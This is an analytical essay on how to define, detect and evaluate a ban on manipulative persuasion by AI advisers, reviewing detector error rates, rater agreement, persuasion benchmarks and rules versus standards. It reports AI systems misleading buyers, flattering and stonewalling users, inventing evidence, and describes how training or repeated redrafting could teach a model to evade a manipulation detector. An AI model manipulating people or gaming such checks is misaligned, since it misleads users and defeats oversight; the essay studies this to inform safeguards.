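If 1 message in 100 breaks the ban, about five flags in six are wrong. The last row uses 8.8%, the share of responses that the judge flagged when the model had only a goal. That share already includes false alarms. If the judge's error rates on those conversations matched the estimates here, only about 4.7% of the responses contained a cue, and half of the flags were wrong.

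This back-calculation is approximate, because the published figures may average over eight separate cues and clear examples are a poor sample of what an AI writes. Another result suggests the false-alarm rate can be lower on harmless conversations. When Akbulut and colleagues had the model simply help a simulated user reach a decision, the judge flagged 1.9% of responses, so its false-alarm rate there was at most about 1.9%. At that rate, if 1 message in 100 broke the ban, about a third of flags would be correct. On hard cases the judge would do worse than either estimate.

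For *MentalManip*, a dataset of film dialogues, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, search a large collection of scripts for manipulation. They examined 1,378 of the dialogues it had flagged and judged only 464 (34%) to be manipulative.

How often messages break the ban depends on what it covers. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of five models in everyday conversations, reports framing in 34.3% of the models' turns. If the ban included framing, a much larger share of flags would be correct, but at least a third of all messages would need review. A ban limited to rare and serious practices would give reviewers less to read, but most of the flagged messages would not break the ban.

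### Innocent messages that look guilty

A detector can seem accurate because its test contains few difficult innocent messages. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, found this problem in four collections used to test detectors of bad arguments. Citing a talk-show host on climate change is a fallacious appeal to authority, whereas citing a climatologist is a sound argument of the same type. A good test needs many sound examples like the second. Two annotators examined 183 supposedly innocent items and found only three that used the same type of argument as a listed fallacy without committing the fallacy.

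Singh and colleagues therefore had a language model write the missing examples. A classifier trained on one of the collections wrongly flagged 16.6% of its ordinary innocent comments but 58.9% of the new ones. Three people checked 72 of the new arguments and found 67 valid. The effect was smaller in a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, whose false alarm rate rose from 24.1% to 37.6%, and nearly absent in Qwen3.6-27B. When the prompt asked only whether an argument was fallacious, not which fallacy it committed, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged a smaller share of the new arguments than of the ordinary comments. The size of the problem therefore depends on the model and the question, but the trained classifier had clearly learned to recognise the type of argument and not its misuse.

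Fallacies are not the same as manipulative cues, but message E, about the hospitals that have stopped using the drug, poses the same problem. A detector that has learned to spot appeals to what other people do will flag the message whether it works as evidence or as social pressure. If the clear negatives in DeepMind's test were mostly calm and neutral, the false-alarm rate for true warnings may be far higher than the estimated 4.6%.

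### Persuasion that hides from the detector

Detectors also miss persuasion when a writer tones it down. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) introduced Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 AI-written persuasive texts in six languages. Four language models produced the texts from news articles, diplomats' posts and arguments on a Reddit forum. They paraphrased the persuasive passages, strengthened the persuasion, made it subtler and harder to detect, or wrote new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary.

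The researchers scored four detectors with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On the English texts, scores hardly changed when a model paraphrased the originals. They rose by about 5% when a model strengthened the persuasion and 10% when it wrote freely, but fell by about 20% when it made the persuasion subtler. GPT-4.1 Mini's score on the news passages fell from 0.74 for the human originals to 0.40 for the subtle versions.

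Even on human writing, the detectors scored only between 0.62 and 0.76. Half of the texts were persuasive, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67. The detectors are also old, and newer models may do better. The scores measure detection of every kind of persuasion, much of which a ban would allow.

The subtle versions used "might" more often and relied more on plain statements. Modzelewski and colleagues did not test whether readers still found them persuasive. If removing loaded words also removes the improper influence, a detector that passes the subtle version is correct. If the influence survives, training an AI against such a detector may teach the AI to write in a style the detector misses.

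### What people agree about

A hospital could have people check every flagged message. If 1% of messages broke the ban, reviewers would read about 550 of every 10,000, which is manageable. But the check is useful only if the reviewers agree with one another.

Early work on propaganda suggested that people and classifiers might not agree. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) paid professional annotators to mark 18 techniques, including loaded language and appeals to fear, in 451 articles. The annotators worked in pairs, and both members of a pair read each article independently. Agreement on which passages used which technique was only 0.24 for one pair and 0.28 for the other. Each pair then discussed every case with a third person and settled on final labels. Individual annotators' original labels matched the final ones much better,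 with scores between 0.39 and 0.74, but these scores do not measure independent agreement because each annotator had helped decide the final labels.

Yes-or-no questions can produce more agreement. In Wang and colleagues' study, three students read each film dialogue and said whether it contained manipulation. All three gave the same answer for 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues, and their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.596. Different studies make this correction in different ways, so comparisons between their scores are rough.

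People also agree fairly well on whether some techniques are present. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports substantial agreement on appeals to fear and loaded language. Agreement was lower on casting doubt, and the researchers dropped that technique from their analysis. Their detector, trained on the corpus that Da San Martino and colleagues began, reached an F1 of 0.79 for fear and 0.80 for loaded language. Such results do not always carry over to other material. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), the scores for appeals to fear or prejudice were 0.15 in Polish, 0.10 in Bulgarian and zero in Russian, although the Russian test had only 42 examples. Scores for loaded language were higher, at 0.32 to 0.68.

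An appeal to fear breaks a sensible ban only if the fear is unwarranted, and people agree much less about that. Chen and Eger (2026), in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, gave annotators 1,176 pairs of an emotional argument and a passage describing its context. Five people rated each pair on questions including whether the strength of the appeal fitted the severity of the situation and whether the appeal was justified overall. The researchers kept only the three raters in each group who agreed best. Even so, the average correlations between raters' rankings ranged from 0.285 to 0.390 across the questions, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two language models matched the final human ratings of justification about as poorly, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.35.

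Chen and Eger also compared 893 pairs of arguments that shared a context but differed in emotional strength. People judged the stronger emotional appeal less justified in only 20.7% of the pairs. Software that measured how emotional a message was would therefore poorly predict which messages people think go too far.

Some violations are hard to detect from the text alone. Da San Martino and colleagues did not ask annotators to label card stacking, the selection of facts that favour one side, because annotators would have had to compare each article with outside sources. Message F uses card stacking by omitting a comparison, so annotators who see only the text might all agree that it is innocent.

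### Careless labels and contested concepts

Two people may label the same message differently because one of them made a mistake, or because there is no agreed answer on whether it counts as non-rational persuasion. Training and clearer instructions can reduce mistakes but cannot resolve a dispute about the concept, although they can hide one by teaching everyone to give the same arbitrary answer.

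Much of the disagreement in Da San Martino and colleagues' study came from annotators missing passages. They seldom gave the same passage different labels, and more often one marked a passage that the other had not. After discussion, 53% of the passages that only one annotator had marked stayed in the final version, so the other had missed them. Ordinary annotators in a preliminary test were also unlikely to recognise propaganda that supported their own beliefs, which is why the researchers hired professionals.

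Raters can also differ in how strict they are. In *CogManip* (2026), which compares human and AI scores for manipulation in 1,680 dialogues, some people's totals ranged from 0 to 120, while the AI judge's stayed mostly between 20 and 40. After the researchers put every rater on a common scale to remove differences in strictness, the correlation between the human and AI scores was 0.459. They regard this as strong support for the judge, but it means either set of scores accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the other.

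Other disagreements persist even when annotators work properly. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (2026) compares two ways of labelling the same kind of posts. Agreement between annotators was 0.594 with a simpler set of categories, but 0.309 when they had to identify the writer's intent. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to posts that fitted several intentions equally well, rather than to unclear guidelines. A ban that depended on what the AI was trying to do would face the same ambiguity.

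Comparing how well an LLM judge agrees with people and how well people agree with one another can show whether disagreement comes from the judge or the concept. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when a user disagrees with them, reports agreement of 0.54 between two experts on what became of the disputed claim. An LLM judge agreed with one of the experts almost as well, at 0.52. A better judge could not raise that figure much, because there is no more consistent human verdict for it to match.

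Agreement is higher when the question is specific. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people decided whether a response committed one particular violation from a written list. They agreed with one another at 0.76 and with the judge at 0.71, on 30 responses per person. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) used a classifier to sort a sales agent's responses into accurate, misleading and false, and its labels matched a person's in all 30 test cases. Another classifier, meant to measure how positive or negative a committee's discussion was, matched only 76.9% of the time, and the researchers abandoned it.

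Drafters could use these results to write a ban that people apply consistently, by having reviewers check whether a death rate is correct or whether the message gives the rate for the alternative drug. But agreement alone does not make a category worth banning. Reviewers could agree perfectly on whether a message contains the word "death", but banning that word would block every honest warning in the example.

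It is still unclear how much of the disagreement over the eight cues in DeepMind's study comes from careless labelling. Akbulut and colleagues plan to refine their definitions and train their raters better, which may well raise the lay raters' scores. But they compare their experts only with the judge and with laypeople, and do not report how closely the experts agreed with one another on the hard cases. If the experts agreed closely, better training could bring other raters into line with them; otherwise, the definitions would need to change.

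## Would passing an evaluation show that a system obeys the ban?

Clearer definitions and better-trained raters would help people judge individual messages, but a hospital has to judge an AI adviser as a whole before letting it write to anyone. The hospital would probably rely on an evaluation, a fixed set of tasks that every model attempts under the same conditions. Researchers have published many evaluations of persuasion and manipulation, and developers run some of them before releasing a model. If these evaluations all measured one stable trait, a good result on any of them would help predict how the system will treat physicians.

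### Nine tests, fifteen models

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests to a common set-up and ran them on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No people took part. In seven tests the listener was another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and in the other two a model scored a piece of writing. The table groups the tests by whether their goal requires manipulating the listener. The last column shows how closely each test's ranking of the models matched their ranking on general ability, measured with two standard tests of reasoning and instruction-following.

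| Test | What the model has to do | Type | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about society or politics | Rational | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify preferring one argument to another | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
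| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a secret word without noticing | Manipulation | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and obtain a donation | Manipulation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | Manipulation | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a three-way debate | Manipulation | Not calculated |

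Dementaviciute and colleagues left Mislead Debate out of most of the analysis because its results were too unstable. The other eight tests had an average correlation of only 0.25 with one another, where 0 means that two rankings are unrelated and −1 means that one reverses the other. Random variation in the scores explains little of the disagreement, since correcting for it raised the average only to 0.29. The agreement came mainly from the weakest models, which most tests placed near the bottom. Among the five frontier models, the average correlation was 0.00, so a regulator's choice of test could largely determine which of them looked safest.

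Scores on the five tests of rational persuasion were moderately correlated (0.56 on average), while scores on the three tests of manipulation were almost uncorrelated (0.03). This is only weak evidence that rational persuasion is one skill and manipulation is several. The researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, so we would expect about one to look significant by chance. The split between rational persuasion and manipulation had a p-value of 0.036 before correction for the number of attempts and 0.39 after it. Controlling for general ability also removed about two-thirds of the gap between the two groups.

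The label "rational" is also misleading for anyone drafting a ban. Benign Request counts as rational persuasion because a model can achieve its goal honestly, but the prompt lists fifteen manipulative strategies the model may use. A model could rank first on this test by breaking the ban in every conversation. All nine tests measure how well a model does when told to persuade, and none checks whether it used only permitted means. Even perfect agreement among the tests would not have shown which models would obey the ban.

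### Unable or unwilling?

A regulator couldn't tell from a low score on the manipulation tests whether a system had refused to manipulate or had tried and failed, because the researchers scored both the same. Claude Fable 5.1 finished in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation, but it refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every round of MakeMePay.

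In False Claim, a model had to write eleven paragraphs supporting a false answer to each of 120 questions, using a different persuasive strategy in each paragraph. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false answer instead of supporting it. Across the fifteen models, the share of paragraphs declined in either way ranged from 12% to 84%, and models that declined more often scored lower (a correlation of −0.81). Among the paragraphs that did support the false answer, GPT-5.6 Sol's convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%.

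If declined attempts never succeed, a model's score is the product of two quantities:

score = w × s

Here w is the share of attempts in which the model does as asked, and s is its success rate in those attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol this gives 0.36 × 0.91, or about 0.33. A model that always did as asked, with the median success rate, would score 0.63, so the more persuasive model would look about half as dangerous. The 91% may somewhat overstate how persuasive GPT-5.6 Sol is, because the model may have supported the false answers easiest to defend. Even so, a low score doesn't show whether a model is weak at persuasion or unwilling to attempt it.

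A model's willingness to comply also makes a large difference when the listeners are people. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points out of 100. GPT-5.2 complied only 21% of the time and more often argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show how persuasive GPT-5.2 would have been if it had complied.

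These results are of some use to a regulator, because a system should refuse when someone orders it to manipulate people. But nobody gives the hospital's AI such an order. It has to convince a sceptical physician of a true conclusion, and it chooses how. A model that refuses to play a con artist might still choose a vivid story to persuade a tired physician, because nothing in its task resembles fraud.

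### Conduct that changes with the task

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* comes closer to measuring conduct. It reports 13,590 scenarios in which six models had a reason to manipulate but did not always have permission. In one environment, a seller answered questions about a product that might be defective. In another, two parties stated how much they valued a resource before dividing it. When the prompt permitted manipulation, the average rank correlation between pairs of the five environments was 0.055. Four of the ten pairs had negative correlations, including debate and sales at −0.54.

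Some of this disagreement arises because the environments used different measures. The debate measured how often a model shifted a panel's beliefs, which depends on skill. A village game measured how many tokens the model kept for itself instead of contributing to a common pool, which need not involve persuading anyone. The sample of six models is also very small. If two rankings of six are unrelated, the standard error of their correlation is about 0.45. The result is a good reason not to infer a model's behavior in one environment from its behavior in another, but it doesn't prove that models lack a general tendency to manipulate.

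The study also examined what made manipulation more common. When a model could gain by misstating facts, the main influence was how hard it would be to succeed honestly, so sellers, for example, misled buyers more when the product was worse. When a model could gain by misrepresenting its own future actions, instructions and incentives mattered more. This pattern held for 35 of 36 combinations of model and environment, including a sixth environment for which the researchers had published their prediction beforehand. But results from the same environment tend to be similar, and a test that allowed for this gave a p-value of 0.106, so six environments are too few to rule out chance. If the pattern is real, an evaluation of the hospital's AI should vary how sceptical the physician is, because an AI that struggles to get a true warning across faces the same kind of pressure to mislead as a seller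 with a defective product.

All six models obeyed an explicit prohibition in the sales environment, but Llama broke the prohibition in the sixth environment, where the AI sorted a manager's email under a hidden instruction to suppress one topic. The Claude model suppressed almost nothing in that environment, even when the prompt permitted it.

More capable models looked safer on False Claim, but they don't on every test of manipulation. On *CogManip*, four of the five models with the highest general ratings (all but GPT-5.4) also had the four highest manipulation scores.

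### Misleading evidence

Even if an evaluation established that a system never uses guilt, flattery or false urgency, the system might keep most of its persuasive power. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation, and were compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and providing facts and evidence.

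Instructions to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. Tailoring messages to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

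The claims became less reliable as the models became more persuasive. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under the other strategies but only 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence. The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
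| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

(The last row is the product of the two above it.) The average conversation lasts nine minutes, so 22 claims would come to one every 24 seconds. The listener is free to examine and reject each claim, as rational persuasion requires, but has no time to do so.

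The false claims were probably a side effect and not the cause of the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, its claims became less accurate but it persuaded no better. Across all conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A rule requiring accuracy might therefore make an honest adviser only slightly less persuasive. It would also leave most of the system's persuasive power in place, including its ability to mislead with a one-sided selection of true facts.

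In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford calls it a good thing that models persuade best with facts and evidence. He acknowledges a more pessimistic view, that each side will search for convenient facts and invent them when it finds none. His optimism is justified only if sound evidence persuades listeners more than unsound evidence does.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions about physics, probability and logic that have definite answers. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered the questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the last conversation, it always argued against the student's own answer. It persuaded the student 76% of the time when it was right and 82%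 of the time when it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen a question on which the student felt unsure, which probably made persuasion easier. In the later experiments, arguing for the right answer did make persuasion more likely when students were very confident of their first answer.

The students did learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only if someone told them the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they followed the adviser 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they were no less likely to follow an adviser with a bad record. The physician in the drug example gets almost no feedback, because the difference of one death a year is too small to distinguish from chance variation. A ban on manipulative cues would still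 have had some effect in these experiments, since flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

Asking the system to justify itself may not help the overseer either. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) focuses on 72 of them who tried to check GPT-4's answers while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned an answer, the model produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. If they still objected, it made claims about its credibility, added more arguments and tried to build rapport.

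The blogger Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer, in which case it was reasonable for the model to defend its answer. The second objection matters more for a ban. An adviser that is right should persist, so persistence is suspicious only if the adviser persists just as much when it is wrong. A ban on non-rational persuasion would also forbid the flattery but allow the flood of statistics, even if every figure were chosen to protect a mistaken conclusion.

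### Training against the detector

A developer whose model failed an evaluation would naturally train it to pass. The simplest way is to use a detector of manipulative cues as part of the reward. Suppose that training rewards a message by

reward = a − λf

where a is the chance that the physician agrees, f is the chance that the detector flags the message, and λ is the size of the penalty. The figures for agreement below are invented. Those for flags roughly match the estimates for DeepMind's judge on clear examples, and assume that the detector cannot see an omission.

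| Message | Agreement (a) | Flagged (f) | Reward if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both death rates | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| A guilt appeal | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| F: only the new drug's deaths | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.675 |

Training would remove the guilt appeal and teach the model to leave out the old drug's deaths. A heavier penalty wouldn't help, because it would reduce the rewards for messages A and F equally. The cue rate would fall and the model would pass, but the physician would be no better informed. The detector would also no longer be a useful test, because the model would have learned to write messages the detector doesn't flag.

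This doesn't always happen. A model gains nothing by evading the detector if the detector catches every profitable form of misconduct, or if honest messages persuade just as well. How much persuasiveness a model loses by being honest therefore matters as much as the detector's accuracy.

Persuasion research offers only indirect evidence. Hackenburg and Tappin's team had a second model predict which of at least twelve candidate replies would persuade best, then sent that reply. With open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had selected for inaccuracy. Selecting for one measurable quality can thus worsen another that isn't measured. Costello and colleagues' experiment with an accuracy instruction is closer to the detector case. The instruction cut the share of plainly false claims made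 for conspiracy theories by about three-quarters, from 22.8% to 5.9%. But in the conversations where the model still argued for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect on belief. A fact-checker would have seen a much greater improvement than the listeners experienced. The researchers changed only the prompt, however, and a model trained for thousands of rounds against a fact-checker might do better or worse.

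A developer can reduce the risk by testing with a second detector that is never used in training. This helps if the two detectors have different weaknesses. Two detectors that read only the transcript would both miss message F, so at least one should have access to the hospital's data.

### What an informative evaluation would measure

An evaluation of obedience should begin with behaviour that nobody has requested, because prompts matter a great deal. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used cues far more often when instructed to. The evaluator could give the AI both drugs' records, ask it to advise physicians who vary in scepticism and tiredness, and check its messages against the records. Recent models often identify conversations as possible tests, so the conversations should resemble ordinary use as closely as possible.

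An evaluation must include many conversations to show that violations are rare. If a system commits no violations in n independent conversations, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a thousand clean conversations, the rate could still be up to about 3 per 1,000, or 30 violations a year in a hospital where the AI gives advice 10,000 times a year. This bound also holds only if the evaluator notices every violation and real conversations resemble the tested ones.

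The low correlations between tasks are a reason to evaluate systems in several domains and publish the result for each. A system that never broke the ban in nine domains but broke it in 20% of conversations in a tenth would have an average rate of only 2%. If the tenth domain was medicine, that average would understate how often the system would break the ban in a hospital.

Evaluators should measure willingness and ability separately. They should count open refusals and quiet corrections, and report success only for the remaining attempts. Developers can also measure ability before the final safety training, when a model refuses less. A system with high ability and low willingness may be safe to use, but the hospital would depend on the system's safeguards continuing to work.

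Finally, an evaluation should compare persuasion towards true and false conclusions, as the symmetry test does for a single method. Let a₁ be the share of true conclusions that listeners accept, a₀ the share of false ones, and p the chance that the system is right. The share of accepted conclusions that are true is:

pa₁ / (pa₁ + (1 − p)a₀)

If listeners accept true and false conclusions at the same rate (a₁ = a₀), the share of accepted conclusions that are true equals p, the share of all the system's conclusions that are true. A listener's agreement then adds no information about whether a conclusion is true. With Jones and Wong's acceptance rates of 76% for true conclusions and 82% for false ones, and a system that is right half the time, 48% of accepted conclusions would be true. If permitted means of persuasion led listeners to accept 76% of true conclusions and 30% of false ones, that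 share would rise to 72%. The evaluator should measure this share without telling listeners the correct answers during the test, because an overseer who had those answers would not need the AI's advice.

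## Should the prohibition be a rule, a standard or a mixture?

The drafters of a ban could decide in advance what counts as a violation by writing a rule, such as "no stories or emotional language". Or they could write a standard, such as "do not play unfairly on the listener's feelings", and leave reviewers to judge each message. Legal scholars have debated this choice for decades, mostly with people in mind, and some of their arguments apply differently when the speaker is an AI system.

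### Rules and standards in legal theory

In *Rules and Standards* (1985), Schlag describes a law as an instruction with a trigger and a response. Clermont's *Rules, Standards, and Such* (2020) quotes Schlag's account of the two pure types, in which a rule has a hard, factual trigger and a fixed response, while a standard has a soft, evaluative trigger and a response that officials can adjust.

People usually argue for rules by criticizing standards, and for standards by criticizing rules. Under a rule, people know beforehand what will get them into trouble, and similar cases are treated alike, but the rule is rigid. A standard fits the circumstances and can accommodate change, but people may not learn what it forbids until a judge decides. Sullivan's *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992) sets out both sides, and Shiffrin's *Inducing Moral Deliberation* (2010) cites Sullivan for much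 of this received view. Schlag suspected that a good deal of legal argument might only recite such "canned" points. A drafter could consider all these arguments and still not know how to word a ban on non-rational persuasion.

The wording of a law can also be a poor guide to how it works. Clermont gives the example of the American test for whether a state's courts have power over a defendant from outside the state. It looks like a rule because it has two yes-or-no conditions, but these are so loose that judges apply the test about as subjectively as any law. Conversely, letting a party amend its pleadings "when justice so requires" sounds like a standard, but federal judges routinely allow prompt amendments early in a case. A ban on emotional appeals that are not "accurate and relevant" would likewise be less of a rule than it looks.

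Clermont therefore proposes asking whether each condition in a law is binary or scalar. "Between five and seven feet tall" is binary, because a man either is or isn't, while "somewhere near six feet tall" is scalar, because men can satisfy it to different degrees. Of the three conditions for an acceptable emotional appeal, the truth of the facts is binary, and relevance is nearly binary once drafters choose between its loose and strict readings. Proportion is scalar, and reviewers have no agreed scale for it. Drafters could write a rule requiring truth and relevance, but they would have to leave proportion to a standard or drop it.

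The rule against stories and emotional language uses the presence of a story as a proxy for an improper effect on the physician's judgement, which is harder to see. The rule is over-inclusive because it blocks message C even when the AI adds both death rates, and under-inclusive because it allows message F, which has no story but leaves out the deaths on the old drug.

These faults come only partly from the rule's form. The legal economist Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), points out that one could take any standard, work out its verdict in every possible case, and enact those verdicts as a rule. The rule would be as accurate as the standard. Real rules are cruder because writing them in such detail would take too much work, and because drafters cannot foresee every case. Clermont cites the philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who said that lawmakers are handicapped by ignorance of fact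 and by "indeterminacy of aim". The drafters of this ban would have both handicaps, since they do not know what tactics future systems will discover and may not have decided how many true warnings they would give up to stop one manipulative message.

### What each form costs

For Kaplow, rules and standards differ only in how much of a law's content is settled before people act and how much afterwards. For example, the drafters of a rule find out once whether stories mislead physicians. Under a standard, a speaker has to consider that question before each message, and a judge may have to consider it again later. Rules therefore suit frequent, similar acts, while standards suit rare or varied ones.

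Suppose a rule costs F₁ to draft and c₁ each time someone applies it, while a standard costs F₂ to draft and c₂ to apply. The rule usually costs more to draft and less to apply. If the two work equally well, the rule is cheaper once the number of acts, n, satisfies:

n > (F₁ − F₂) / (c₂ − c₁)

A rule and a standard break even when the number of acts equals the extra cost of drafting the rule divided by the saving per act. In an example with invented figures, the rule "no stories or emotional language" costs 100,000 to draft and 0.001 per message to apply, while a standard costs 10,000 to draft and 0.01 per message to apply. The extra drafting cost is 90,000 and the saving is 0.009 per message, so the two break even at 10 million messages.

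However, the two forms rarely work equally well. Suppose the rule wrongly blocks 5% of all messages and misses violations in 1%, while the standard makes each kind of error in 2%. Let a missed violation count as a loss of 1. The table gives the average loss per message, excluding the cost of drafting.

| Cost per message | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the law | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Missed violations | 0.010 | 0.020 |
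| Wrong blocks, if each costs 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| **Total if a wrong block costs 0.10** | **0.016** | **0.032** |
| Wrong blocks, if each costs 1 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| **Total if a wrong block costs 1** | **0.061** | **0.050** |

If wrongly blocking a message does little harm, the rule causes half as much harm per message as the standard. If a wrong block does as much harm as a missed violation, because a true warning went unheard, the standard causes less harm. The standard becomes the better choice once a wrong block does about 0.63 times as much harm as a missed violation.

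Even when a rule saves on each message, it is worth drafting only if it covers enough messages. At a cost of 0.10 per wrong block, the rule saves 0.016 per message and recovers its extra drafting cost after about 5.6 million messages. A hospital whose AI sends 10,000 messages a year would need more than 560 years to recover that cost, so it should not pay for its own rule. A chatbot with tens of millions of daily users would recover it within a day. A regulator or a large developer can therefore afford to draft detailed rules that a single hospital cannot, although the hospital could adopt theirs.

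The rule may also need revision, since rules usually adapt less well than standards to new circumstances. If the drafters had to spend another 100,000 a year revising it to address new tactics, the rule would have to cover at least 6.25 million messages a year for its savings to pay for the revisions.

### When the speaker is an AI system

An AI system sends many similar messages, which favours rules, but software can also reduce the work of judging each case. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Casey and Niblett predict that this will remove the trade-off between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands called micro-directives. A citizen facing a choice would receive the command for that situation. In a later essay, *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, Casey and Niblett compare a standard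 to a yield sign and a rule to a stop sign. Smart traffic lights, which adjust to the traffic at a junction, are an early step towards micro-directives.

A regulator could apply this idea to persuasion by publishing software that approves or rejects a draft message before the AI sends it. Suppose this lowered the cost of applying the standard to 0.001 per message, the same as the rule. If a wrong block costs 0.10, the standard would then cost 0.023 per message, still more than the rule's 0.016, because the standard misses more violations. The standard would cost less than the rule once a wrong block cost more than about 0.33, compared with 0.63 without the software. Making the standard less costly to apply therefore helps it, but which form costs less overall depends mainly on errors.

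Casey and Niblett also recognise that a machine needs a precise objective. A legislature can set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour without saying how it weighed accidents against travel time, but an algorithm designed only to minimise accidents would set the limit at zero. Similarly, software designed only to minimise manipulation would stop the AI from sending anything. The lawmaker would have to state how many true warnings are worth losing to prevent one manipulative message, a judgement that a vaguely worded ban allows everyone to avoid. Lawmakers would still have to make this judgement even if better technology could apply it.

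An AI could also keep redrafting a manipulative message until the approval software passed it. If the software caught 94% of violations, about the same share as DeepMind's judge caught on clear examples, and its errors on different drafts were independent, an AI that tried 20 manipulative drafts would have roughly a 71% chance of getting at least one through. A regulator could limit the number of drafts, or record every rejected one so that repeated attempts became evidence against the developer.

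An old objection to rules is that they have loopholes. Clermont reports that Casey said in a lecture that people who know exactly what a law says are better equipped to evade it. A loophole spreads among people as they hear about it, but an AI system can learn one in training without anyone looking for it, and every copy of the model then uses it. The rule's 1% of missed violations is therefore unlikely to stay fixed. In the example where judgement takes little effort and wrong blocks do little harm, the standard becomes the better choice if evasion raises the rule's misses above 1.7% of messages.

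Shiffrin quotes a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice David Souter argued that a penalty should be reasonably predictable, so that even Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only to avoid punishment, can see what is at stake. That is fair to people, but a system trained to win agreement and avoid a penalty closely resembles the bad man. The more exactly it can predict the penalty, the closer it can safely come to prohibited persuasion in order to win agreement.

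Under a standard, such a system can instead argue that its message was acceptable. Someone has to decide whether a frightening story was proportionate, and the AI can defend the story by saying that a person will die every year, or attack a rival's story by saying that an individual physician would cause one extra death in 200 years. Both statements are true in the drug example. If the reviewer is a tired official or another language model, the AI may win approval through the kind of persuasion the ban is supposed to prevent. Reviewers could reduce this danger by checking the message against the hospital's records without hearing the AI's defence, or by also hearing an opponent, as a court would. These precautions don't affect the AI's own judgement before it sends a message. A model that has learned to prefer agreement may interpret "unfairly" in whatever way lets it send the more persuasive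 draft.

Officials can abuse a standard too. Casey also pointed out in the lecture that strict laws commit a government in advance, so it cannot twist them later. A ministry with the power to punish "unfair persuasion" could use it against an AI that had persuaded many people of an embarrassing truth. A rule about missing comparison figures would be much harder to misuse in this way.

Shiffrin defends vague standards by arguing that they make people think. One of her examples is the Shared Space movement in traffic design, whose supporters removed signs, road markings and humps from European villages. Drivers who could no longer rely on signals paid more attention to one another, and speeds and the severity of accidents fell. In her view, having to ask whether an action is fair or reasonable exercises a moral capacity that following a rule by rote does not.

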